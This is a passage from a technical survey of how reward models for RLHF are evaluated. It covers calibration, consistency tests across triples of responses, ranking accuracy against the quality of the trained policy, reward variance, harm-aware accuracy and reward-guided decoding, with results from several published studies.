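Log loss is least sensitive to errors where reward gaps are wide. For small errors, log loss exceeds its minimum by about p(1 − p)/2 times the squared error in the gap, where p is the preference probability, and p(1 − p) falls from 0.20 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a reward model with small errors in its scores must also predict preferences well, but a model that predicts preferences well can still have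 large errors in its scores. For example, gaps of 5 and 8 predict preference shares of 99.3% and 99.97%, which few test sets could distinguish, yet at β = 1 they lead to policies whose odds of choosing the preferred response over the other differ by a factor of 20.

### Calibration curves and their slope

A calibration curve does show the direction of the error. The evaluator converts each learned gap into a predicted probability, groups pairs with similar predictions, and plots the share of labels that agree with the prediction in each group against the group's average prediction. If the predictions are right, the points lie on the diagonal. The doubled model's points lie below it, since its predictions of 88% come true 73% of the time and those of 98% come true 88% of the time. The squashed model has points on both sides, since its predictions of 52% come true 73% of the time and those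 of 94 to 95% come true 85% of the time.

The evaluator must order each pair by the reward model's scores, not by the label. If the preferred response always came first, the observed share of pairs in which the first response is preferred would be 100% in every group. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses data in which the preferred item always comes second, and its diagrams cover only half the probability range. Half the range is enough for a Bradley-Terry model, because swapping the two responses changes a prediction of 88% to 12%.

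To estimate the error in scale, one can fit a slope k to the labels, modeling the probability of a preference as σ(k × learned gap). The slope is 1 for the true reward and 0.5 for the doubled one. A slope below 1 means the learned gaps are too wide overall, and dividing β by k corrects this if the relation is otherwise linear. The estimate needs few labels because every pair contributes to it. With labels spread evenly over the six toy pairs, the standard error for the true reward is about 1.8/√n, so 1,000 labels give the slope to within about 0.11. For the doubled model, 100 labels are enough to place the slope between 0.32 and 0.68.

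A single slope can still be misleading. The squashed model has a slope of about 0.66, but no rescaling would fix it. The reward that doubles every gap on one prompt and halves every gap on another has slopes of 0.5 and 2 on those prompts, but a fit to both gives 0.67, which is wrong for each. One label per prompt is too few to fit a slope for each prompt, but an evaluator can fit one for each kind of prompt, such as recipes and medical questions.

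Published work more often reports the expected calibration error, which is the average vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each group. This error can be zero even for a useless reward model. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair, and if the order of the responses is random, half the labels will favour the first. The problem is visible in the model's log loss, which is 0.693.

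*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration error of Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, using the predicted probability that each of the four responses is the correct one. Better-calibrated models tended to have higher benchmark scores, with the strongest correlation for safety and focus and the weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. The paper's printed formula divides raw scores by their sum, whereas a Bradley-Terry model uses exponentiated scores, so the formula may be shorthand. On the original RewardBench, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports three models with accuracies of 69.6%, 81.0% and 90.9%, and calibration errors of 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2%, respectively.

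Neither result is much evidence for or against slope-1 linearity. Benchmark pairs have a definite right answer, so the ideal prediction is 100%, and a model with wider gaps looks better as long as it orders the pairs correctly. If every toy label favoured the better response, the doubled model would have a lower log loss (0.07) than the true reward (0.21). Calibration tests the size of the gaps only when the labels are individual human choices, including their inconsistencies.

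### Adding up around a triple

Evaluating a reward model with log loss and calibration assumes that some reward underlies the labels. The earlier cycle test can check this assumption with only three responses. In the toy case, the log-odds of *a* over *b* (1) and of *b* over *c* (1) should add up to those of *a* over *c* (2). Any reward model passes because its reward gaps always add up, so the test evaluates only the labels. It requires repeated labels for each pair.

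The variances of the three measured log-odds also add, so with n labels on each pair, the standard error of the discrepancy is about 4.4/√n in the toy case. A discrepancy must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% level.

| True discrepancy | Labels on each pair | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 460 |
| 0.5 | 620 | 1,850 |
| 0.1 | 15,000 | 46,000 |

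The earlier example of uneven attention, in which the fitted reward put *b* above *a*, had a discrepancy of 1, so a few hundred labels would expose it. Subtler failures are too small to detect this way. For example, if the labellers followed the Thurstone model and chose *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* 73% of the time, they would choose *a* over *c* 89% of the time instead of the 88% that the relation implies, a discrepancy of 0.1.

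Pooling many triples makes the test more sensitive. Xing tested 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models, about 200 per pair, and found no convincing evidence against the Bradley-Terry model in any single triple. Across all the pairs, however, 4.2% of the squared log-odds were cyclic. In 2,000 sets of votes simulated from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, the cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the sets reached 4.2%. The result weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. The misfit was also small, at 0.0034 bits per vote, and part of that was sampling noise, so the Bradley-Terry model can be a good approximation even if it is false.

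### Substitutes for the true reward

Because measuring gaps from labels is expensive, evaluators often use a substitute for the true reward and apply the metrics meant for a known reward.

A stronger reward model can score any response, but it may share the weaker model's errors. If both favour long answers, their gaps will agree and the residual variance will be small. Language models used as judges have similar problems. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) notes that treating a judge's labels as human labels can move the fitted reward away from the human one, and that a judge calibrated on one distribution of pairs may not be calibrated on another. Suppose a judge predicts 73% for two kinds of pair, while the human shares are 83% and 63%. The judge is calibrated on an even mixture of the two, but wrong by 10 points on a test set containing only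 one kind. A sensible precaution is to collect about a thousand human labels, fit the substitute's calibration slope for each kind of prompt and for long and short responses, and use the substitute only where the slopes are similar.

Numerical ratings measure the gap between two responses without hundreds of votes on each pair. But a step from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale may not equal a step from 4 to 5, and two excellent responses both get a 5 even if one is much better. Because fine-grained ratings are noisy, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* merges them into bad, normal and good before measuring calibration. If the rated responses also have preference labels, an evaluator can convert each step into a reward gap by checking how often people prefer a 5 to a 4, a 4 to a 3 and so on.

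Given such gaps, one can compute the Pearson distance correlation from *ResponseRank* (2025), which correlates the sizes of the true and learned gaps and ignores their signs. On the six toy pairs, the doubled model scores 1, the swapped model 0.76 and the squashed model 0.49. A reward model that reversed the whole order would also score 1, so the metric has to be used alongside ranking accuracy.

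Tasks with checkable answers can be graded without human judgment. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took prompts from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. For each prompt, they sampled 32 responses from the same language model and checked them automatically. They discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, partly because a lucky guess can come with nonsensical reasoning.

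If the true reward is 1 or 0, slope-1 linearity requires all correct responses to a prompt to have the same score, all incorrect ones to have another, and the gap between the two to be the same for every prompt. But correctness is only part of quality. A reward model that gives a higher score to the clearer of two correct proofs would fail this test, though most people would agree with that ranking. Frick and colleagues assume that experts always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, but acknowledge that correctness and human preference do not necessarily align.

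### The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, try to do without both a true reward and a substitute. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) tests whether a reward model ranks a series of policies correctly, when the right order follows from how the policies were made. It starts from pairs of trajectories, which are records of an agent's states and actions:

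1. Assume that all the preferred trajectories come from an expert policy that is optimal for the unknown true reward, and all the rejected ones from a worse policy.
2. Estimate from the expert's behaviour how valuable each action is in each state.
3. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories, then improve it in small steps. Each step multiplies the probability of an action by the exponential of its estimated advantage. In theory every new policy has a higher true value than the last.
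4. Let each policy act from the starting states in the data, and rank the policies by the total reward that the candidate reward model gives them.
5. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between this ranking and the order in which the policies were made, and average it over the starting states.

Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on a small grid world and a simulated running robot, using reward models they had built to be progressively worse.

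| Reward model | Grid world | Running robot |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (grid world) or random (robot) | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC is more discriminating than an older metric based on pairwise comparisons, which gave the first four a perfect score of 1. But PPAC tests order, not linearity. Wang and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the coefficient unchanged, so PPAC cannot detect the doubled model's error.

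PPAC can't detect curvature for single responses either. Suppose the estimated values are exact and the series starts from the uniform toy policy. Each step moves probability towards responses with higher true reward, and any reward model with the right order gives a higher average score after each step. The squashed model therefore gets a perfect coefficient, and so does the swapped model, because the steps move far more probability to *a* than between *c* and *d*. PPAC would give all four candidates a score of 1, though their regrets at β = 1 range from 0 to 0.245.

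The first assumption also fits language models poorly, since the chosen response in a preference pair is often just the better of two ordinary samples. Wang and colleagues describe a high score as closer to a necessary condition than a sufficient one, and as valid only within the range of the trajectories provided.

### When the labellers disagree

Labels usually come from many people, so a 73% share for *a* can have different causes. Everyone might find *a* somewhat better but sometimes choose carelessly, or 73% of people might always prefer *a* and the rest always prefer *b*. The log-odds are about 1 in both cases, but in the second they measure the size of the majority, not a difference in quality. Suppose the majority gains 1 point from getting *a* instead of *b*, and everyone else loses 10. Then *a* is worse by about 2 points on average, so the labels get even the order wrong, and ranking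 accuracy is as unreliable as log loss. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to single-reward training in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, and add that optimisation then amplifies the majority's view.

The triple test can detect some kinds of disagreement between labellers. If half the labellers guess and the other half have reward gaps twice as large as in the toy case, the pooled log-odds are 0.80 for *a* over *b*, 0.80 for *b* over *c* and 1.05 for *a* over *c*. The first two sum to 0.55 more than the third, a discrepancy that would be detectable with about 370 labels on each pair. But if each person's liking for a response is the true reward plus a fixed personal quirk, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, the pooled choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and log loss, calibration and the triple test all fail to reveal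 the disagreement.

Asking the same people again would separate the two explanations. People who each choose *a* with probability 73% would repeat their answer 61% of the time, while people with fixed tastes would always repeat it. The second round has to come late enough that they don't answer from memory.

Halpern and colleagues train several reward models to reproduce the disagreement among people. They call the collection pairwise calibrated if the share of models that prefer a response matches the share of people who do. They then train a separate policy on each model. They prove that a small collection can come close to this calibration, using a number of models proportional to 1/ε for an average squared error of ε. A calibrated collection need not reproduce the real groups of labellers, because infinitely many mixtures of people produce the same shares. In their experiments the collections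 matched the shares better than the best single reward could, but the comparison treated a single reward as predicting 0% or 100% for every pair. A Bradley-Terry reward that predicted 73% would match the toy labels perfectly. Pairwise calibration also uses only the order of each model's scores, so it doesn't test whether any of the rewards is linear in what its group wants.

Small panels inflate the measured error in such comparisons. If five people label *a* and *b*, chance adds about 0.04 to the expected squared difference between the predicted and observed shares, which is more than the doubled model's real squared error of 0.02. Chance adds the same amount for every reward model, so it does not change which model has the lowest expected error.

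Recording more than the choice could also help distinguish a near tie from a flaw that labellers missed. In an experiment that Xing analysed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits). The response time contained 0.035 bits, and fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Annotation platforms could easily record response times, but the same relation is unlikely to hold for long texts, where labellers spend much of the time reading.

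## What experiments show about accuracy and its alternatives

Best-of-n selection depends only on how a reward model orders responses, while KL-regularised training also depends on the size of the gaps between their rewards. Accuracy should therefore predict the quality of a best-of-n policy better than that of a trained policy. Several groups have measured how well accuracy predicts policy quality, usually by producing one policy from each of several reward models and correlating the models' accuracy with the policies' quality.

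### Ten reward models that take turns as the true reward

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used the same set of about 112,400 preference pairs each time but flipped a different share of the labels for each reward model. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies. The resulting 90 combinations are far from independent because they come from only ten models.

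The researchers used each reward model to produce two policies, one by best-of-n sampling with n = 1,280 and the other by PPO without a KL penalty. Neither policy was trained offline. Each policy's score was its gain in true reward divided by the gain from optimising the true reward directly with the same settings. The researchers call this score regret, although it rises as the policy improves. It also leaves out the KL term of the RLHF objective.

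| Relation between accuracy on RewardBench and policy quality | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate model's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row would be 1 if the most accurate reward model always gave the best policy, and 0.5 if it always gave the second-best. Accuracy predicts best-of-n better than PPO, as expected. Wen and colleagues describe the relation as weak, which seems harsh for correlations of 0.6 to 0.75. They also found that policies still varied considerably when the reward models had similar accuracy, which is more troubling for a developer choosing between two good reward models.

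The correlation also depends on the reward models being compared. Flipping labels produces a series of models that runs from clean to very noisy, and almost any sensible metric would rank them roughly in order. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well for reward models trained on different amounts of data than for reward models of different sizes. The researchers suggest that the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar.

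They also asked what accuracy ought to imply about overoptimisation, the point at which the proxy reward keeps rising but the true reward doesn't follow. Suppose that the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. A policy that gains one point of learned reward then gains on average only a fraction d of a point of true reward, where d is the true reward's share of the total variance. Wen and colleagues calculated the link with accuracy numerically, but their integral has a simple form:

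accuracy = 1 − arccos(√d) / π

At 60% accuracy, only about 10% of the apparent gain is real, rising to half at 75% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. If the assumptions held, a developer could use accuracy to work out exactly how far to trust the reward model. But the best-of-n results contained clear outliers. Hardly any proxy caused a decline as optimisation got stronger when one model served as the true reward, but nearly all of them did with another, at similar levels of accuracy. Independent noise is therefore too simple an account of the errors, as would be expected if some of them fall on particular kinds of response that optimisation favours.

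### Choosing better test pairs

Some of the unexplained variation comes from which responses are paired in the test set. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the chosen responses ranked near the top under the true reward and the rejected ones in the middle. For best-of-n, it was most predictive when the pairs consisted of a middling response and a poor one. The researchers attribute this difference to PPO moving the policy further, which makes mistakes among good responses matter more. Their explanation fits the earlier result that regret depends on the reward model's errors on responses from the optimal and trained policies.

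Sampling the test responses from the language model that would later be optimised made less difference. Of the five sources tested, it gave the highest correlation for PPO (0.65, against 0.61 for the original RewardBench responses) but the lowest for best-of-n (0.64, against 0.75). The quality of the responses seems to matter more than which model wrote them, at least among ordinary language models.

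How well accuracy predicts performance also depends on the prompts used to measure it. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n performance on mathematics, while accuracy on the other categories had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. PPO did not show this match between categories. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted PPO performance on chat prompts better than accuracy on chat prompts did (correlations of 0.61 and 0.35), perhaps because one policy learns from all the prompts together.

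Wen and colleagues then increased the number of responses per prompt from two to five, which let them compare accuracy with other metrics. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with policy quality, averaged over 64 random samples of the test responses.

| Metric, computed for each prompt | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
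| Kendall correlation | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| ξ correlation | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

The ξ correlation, a newer rank measure by Sourav Chatterjee, does slightly better than the other rank measures. Its lead is no larger than the gap of 0.01 to 0.015 between accuracy and Kendall's correlation. Without ties, those two are the same measure on different scales, so that gap can only reflect ties and sampling. Using five responses per prompt instead of two helps by only 0.02 to 0.03. When the total number of responses was fixed, more responses for fewer prompts generally predicted better than the reverse, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When the number of noisy pairwise comparisons was fixed instead, the extra responses per prompt helped for best-of-n but not significantly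 for PPO.

The Pearson correlation is the only measure in the table that responds to curvature within a prompt, and it did no better than the rank measures. This is little evidence against the linear condition, because the right order is enough for best-of-n and for the optimum of PPO without a KL penalty. The reward models also differed mainly in label noise, which damages both the order of the rewards and the gaps between them, so a metric for one will usually track the other.

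Calibration did poorly because of how the researchers measured it. They compared each predicted probability with how often the reward model agreed with the true order, so the labels contained no human inconsistency. Such labels favour wide gaps between rewards, as do benchmark pairs with a definite right answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether calibration on real human choices would predict anything.

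An appendix adds a KL penalty to PPO, which ought to make the size of the gaps matter more.

| KL penalty | Spearman correlation of accuracy with policy quality | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Accuracy became better at ordering the policies as a whole but worse at picking the best one. The main experiment gave 0.61 for the same reward models without a penalty, so differences of 0.1 between rows may be noise. The measure of quality still ignores the KL divergence, so a policy could score well here while doing badly on the objective that the penalty defines.

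### Policies ranked by human votes

The best evidence in favour of accuracy comes from Frick and colleagues, who trained policies offline and had people judge the results. They took nine popular reward models and used each one to label training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. Collect 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from real users and the rest from two benchmarks, and sample 16 responses to each from the starting model.
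2. Let the reward model score the 16 responses. The highest-scoring one becomes the chosen response.
3. Pick a rank at random, the same for every reward model, and take the response at that rank as the rejected one.
4. Train the starting model on these pairs with DPO.

The researchers then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena alongside three unmodified Llama models. Over six days in September 2024, users who didn't know which models they were comparing cast 12,190 votes. The table shows the resulting scores, each with a 95% interval of about ±10 points, next to the reward model's accuracy at preferring a correct answer to an incorrect one.

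| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (starting model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
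| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced a policy no better than the starting model, although all nine had done well on RewardBench. The largest of them, with 340 billion parameters, produced the worst policy. The best and worst policies differed by 44 points on the Arena's scale, which means that users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time.

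Accuracy on correctness misses some large differences, such as the one between the two InternLM models. Accuracy on human preferences did better. Frick and colleagues measured it on 16,038 earlier Arena votes between 20 language models, and it predicted the policies' scores better than any other metric they tried on those votes. The highest correlation was 0.77, or 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt. They attribute the second figure to a policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any one domain. Among these strong reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' scores.

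The experiment has only nine reward models, which limits how much one can conclude. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, even before correcting for picking the best of many metrics and domains. All nine policies also come from the same starting model. Still, the policies were trained offline, the votes came from people, and the result favours the simplest metric, so the experiment deserves more weight than a sample of nine normally would.

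### Whether that experiment could reveal distorted gaps

This experiment used the reward models only to rank the 16 responses. The highest-scoring response is the chosen one, and the response at the selected rank is the rejected one. Applying any increasing function to the scores therefore leaves every training pair the same. In the toy case, the shifted, doubled and squashed models would create the same dataset as the true reward, and DPO would train the same policy on it. Only the swapped model would produce different pairs, on the prompts where it picks *d* in place of *c*.

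So the design couldn't have revealed a failure of linearity in a reward model. A metric of gap sizes could predict the outcome only indirectly, by providing information about the order. Accuracy predicted the outcome better than the other metrics did, which is good evidence that it is the right test for reward models used to choose training pairs, but the result provides no evidence about reward models whose scores enter the loss.

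The results from Frick and colleagues also do not show that the trained policies had log-ratio rewards linear in human preferences. This is unlikely because the top response is preferred in every pair and the other 15 are never compared with each other, so the labels would not determine the reward gaps even if they came from the true reward. The experiment measured which policies people preferred, not how close any of them came to the best policy for a given β.

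Two of their other metrics compare language models, so they don't test whether a reward model captures the size of the preference between two responses to the same prompt. The "row-wise Pearson correlation" compares the win rates between language models that a reward model implies with the win rates in the human votes. The Brier score measures the squared error of predicted probabilities in comparisons between language models. The row-wise correlation had some predictive power, though less than accuracy, while rank correlations between whole leaderboards had almost none.

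With a small change, the labels would have depended on the size of the reward gaps. The researchers could have drawn each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability that the scores imply, instead of always choosing the higher-scoring response. The squashed model's labels would then favor *a* over *b* only 52% of the time, and DPO would train on those labels. Regression on the reward gaps, as in the distillation method of Fisch and colleagues, would use the gaps even more directly.

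### Reward variance and the speed of training

In online training, the reward's size affects every update. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, which sample responses and make those with above-average rewards more likely. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, no response scores far above average and the updates are tiny.

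The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two such responses. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance under the starting policy)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one, and accuracy doesn't appear in it. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient vanishes when the variance is low. That result doesn't rule out the gradient growing quickly once training begins, so the proof also shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small.

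Multiplying all the rewards by a constant also changes their variance, but a developer can undo that by normalising the scores or adjusting the learning rate and β. It is harder to correct a reward model that gives unusual responses widely different scores but ordinary responses nearly the same score. Such a model can rank every pair correctly and still give the policy almost nothing to learn from.

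A second theorem shows that, for policies that store a separate score for each response, there is always a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy, and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher reward than the rest and may rank all the others backwards. In the toy case, such a model would put *a* first and reverse *b*, *c* and *d*, for an accuracy of 50%. With a thousand possible responses, a model built the same way would have an accuracy of 0.2%.

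To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy ("on-policy" pairs) from 0 to 100%. The remaining pairs came from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. After normalisation, the models compared as follows.

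| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

A policy was trained on each reward with RLOO, an online policy-gradient method. Training on the compressed reward increased the true reward much more slowly than training on several of the less accurate models. In the first few passes over the data, training on one of the learned reward models even worked better than training on the true reward itself, which had fairly low variance.

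This is the most direct evidence against the claim that order is enough. The compressed model differs from the true reward only by an order-preserving change, so accuracy can't distinguish them, yet the policies improved at different rates. The correlations after one pass over the data also support this conclusion. Reward variance had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the gain in true reward, compared with 0.20 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.54 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.83. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them built to break the link with accuracy, so even 0.71 could be due to chance. The comparison between the two perfectly accurate rewards doesn't depend on these correlations.

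The experiment measures how quickly true reward rises, whereas slope-1 linearity concerns where training should end. With longer training on a learned reward, the gains in true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Razin and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. This is an advantage under the RLHF objective that comparing true reward after a fixed number of steps doesn't show.

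Reward variance cannot replace a test of linearity either. Under the uniform toy policy, the true reward has a variance of 1.25 and the squashed reward 1.58. Judged by variance, the squashed model would look better for training, because the large gap between *d* and the other responses raises the variance more than the tiny gaps among *a*, *b* and *c* lower it. A reward that meets the linear condition always has the same variance as the true reward, even when that variance is low.

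In another experiment, the researchers trained several starting policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model depended on the starting policy and was not always the most accurate one. One small reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

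None of this applies directly to offline training. If a developer labeled pairs the way Frick and colleagues did, the compressed reward would produce the same pairs as the true reward and so cause no delay.

### Errors that do no harm

A later paper from the same group looks at individual mistakes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, start from a simple policy with a separate score for each response, trained without a KL penalty. At each moment, the score of a response grows at a rate of

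probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Two kinds of reward error matter little according to this formula. If a response's learned reward is below the policy's average, its probability will generally fall, and it hardly matters whether the reward is slightly or far too low, unless the response is actually the best one. If a response is very unlikely, a wrong reward for it has little effect because the rate is proportional to the response's probability.

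The second claim is compatible with the earlier example of response *e*, which started with a probability of 0.001 and took over the policy, because the two results cover different lengths of training. The guarantee from Shang and colleagues holds for a fixed training time, and the probability below which an error is harmless shrinks exponentially as that time grows. Response *e* takes over at the optimum, which a short training run may not reach. A developer who stops early is therefore safer from rare errors than the regret formula implies, but longer training gradually removes that protection.

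Some reward model errors even help the policy learn the best response sooner. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The policy's average reward is −0.62, and the mediocre response's score initially grows more than 17 times as fast as the best one's. Once the policy gives the mediocre response nearly all the time, its average reward is close to 0.8, so the best response has only a small advantage and progress almost stops. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response's score rises. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can avoid an arbitrarily long delay.

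The same effect appeared in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to follow two formatting instructions in each response. With a reward of 0.5 for each instruction, it sometimes learned only the easier one. With a reward given only when it followed both, it could learn both. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, either reward worked.

These errors help only because of the goal and the limited time. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy often gives substantial probability to good but imperfect responses. In the toy case at β = 1, it gives *b* a probability of 24%, and a reward model that scored *b* as the worst response would remove most of that probability.

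### Harm-aware accuracy

From this analysis, Shang and colleagues derive a more lenient version of ranking accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts an example as wrong if a rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one. Harm-aware accuracy does not count this as an error if every rejected response scores below the average learned reward of the policy's outputs. Computing it requires samples from the policy, so a reward model's harm-aware accuracy can differ from one policy to another.

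In the toy case, the swapped model puts *d* (0.5) above *c* (0.4), but both scores are below its average of about 1.5 under the uniform policy, so its harm-aware accuracy is 100%. A model that swaps *a* and *b* stays at 83%, because *b* then has the highest score of all. Unlike ordinary accuracy, harm-aware accuracy separates a nearly harmless error from a harmful one. It still measures order within each pair, though, and the squashed model gets 100%.

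In the main experiment, the researchers trained four language models of one to three billion parameters with each of 13 public reward models, again using RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM as the true reward. They averaged the gain in true reward over three runs. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation with this gain than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually gave a gain closer to the best of the 13 than choosing by ordinary accuracy. A further variant that gave less weight to improbable responses didn't help consistently.

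Even so, every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these results alone shows that the metric predicts anything. The improvement is more convincing because it recurred with another dataset, another stand-in for the true reward, and a GPT model as judge. The choice of test examples also mattered, as accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on the prompts used for training.

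These correlations are far lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO, probably because the two studies used different kinds of reward models. Wen and colleagues' models shared an architecture and differed in how many labels were wrong, while the 13 public models differ in size, training data and method, and so in the kinds of mistakes they make. A developer choosing from a public leaderboard is also comparing models that differ in these ways. Shang and colleagues suspect that rankings contain too little information about the true reward for any metric based on them to work reliably.

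### Reward-guided decoding

Some developers use a reward model without training a policy or generating complete candidates. In reward-guided decoding, the language model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

log-probability of the token + λ × reward of the text so far

This is attractive for personalisation, since training a separate policy for every user would cost too much. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether accuracy is a good way to choose a reward model for personalisation. They compared it with policy accuracy, the share of pairs for which the combined score, summed over all tokens, is higher for the response the user preferred. The table shows results on summaries of Reddit posts with the largest of three language models (1.7 billion parameters).

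| Method | Reward model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRE | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU-Avg | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| One reward model for all users | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| One model for all users, reward averaged over tokens | 38.7% | 62.5% |
| No reward model | – | 64.6% |

Only LoRE, which combines a few shared reward functions in proportions fitted to each user, beat the language model on its own. The Kendall correlation between the two kinds of accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31 across the three language models, and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM, a dataset of more varied preferences.

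We should expect a weak relation for at least two reasons. The accuracy test uses complete responses, but decoding requires rewards for unfinished text. Decoding also weighs the reward against the log-probability, so the reward's scale matters. Doubling every reward leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on decoding as doubling λ, which plays the role of 1/β. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

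Low policy accuracy isn't always a fault, either. If the rewards for partial texts added up to the reward of the whole response, the combined score would be the log-probability under the optimal policy for β = 1/λ, plus a constant. That policy can correctly give the worse of two responses the higher probability, as in the earlier example with starting odds of 1 to 9. In the comparison with no reward model, Rezk and colleagues also divide the score without a reward model by response length but not the other scores, so part of the difference may come from length.

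Their second test avoids these difficulties by evaluating generated text. They built a benchmark from researchers' abstracts and the titles those researchers had chosen, and measured how closely each generated title resembled the real one. Methods whose accuracy differed by 20 percentage points produced titles of almost the same quality. For language models with at least three billion parameters, including some of the user's past preferences in the prompt worked better than using any of the reward models. At seven billion parameters, this prompting method scored about 3 points higher than the best reward method on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words. Similarity to one real title is a narrow measure of what a user wants, but unlike policy accuracy, it isn't a ranking test.

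Ranking responses by personal preference is also hard for reward models. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), no general-purpose reward model reached 76% accuracy in any domain. Some of the accuracy differences between methods may therefore be between mediocre reward models, none of which could guide generation well.

### Linear measures and offline policies

These experiments use rewards in quite different ways, which determines what each could have found out about linearity.

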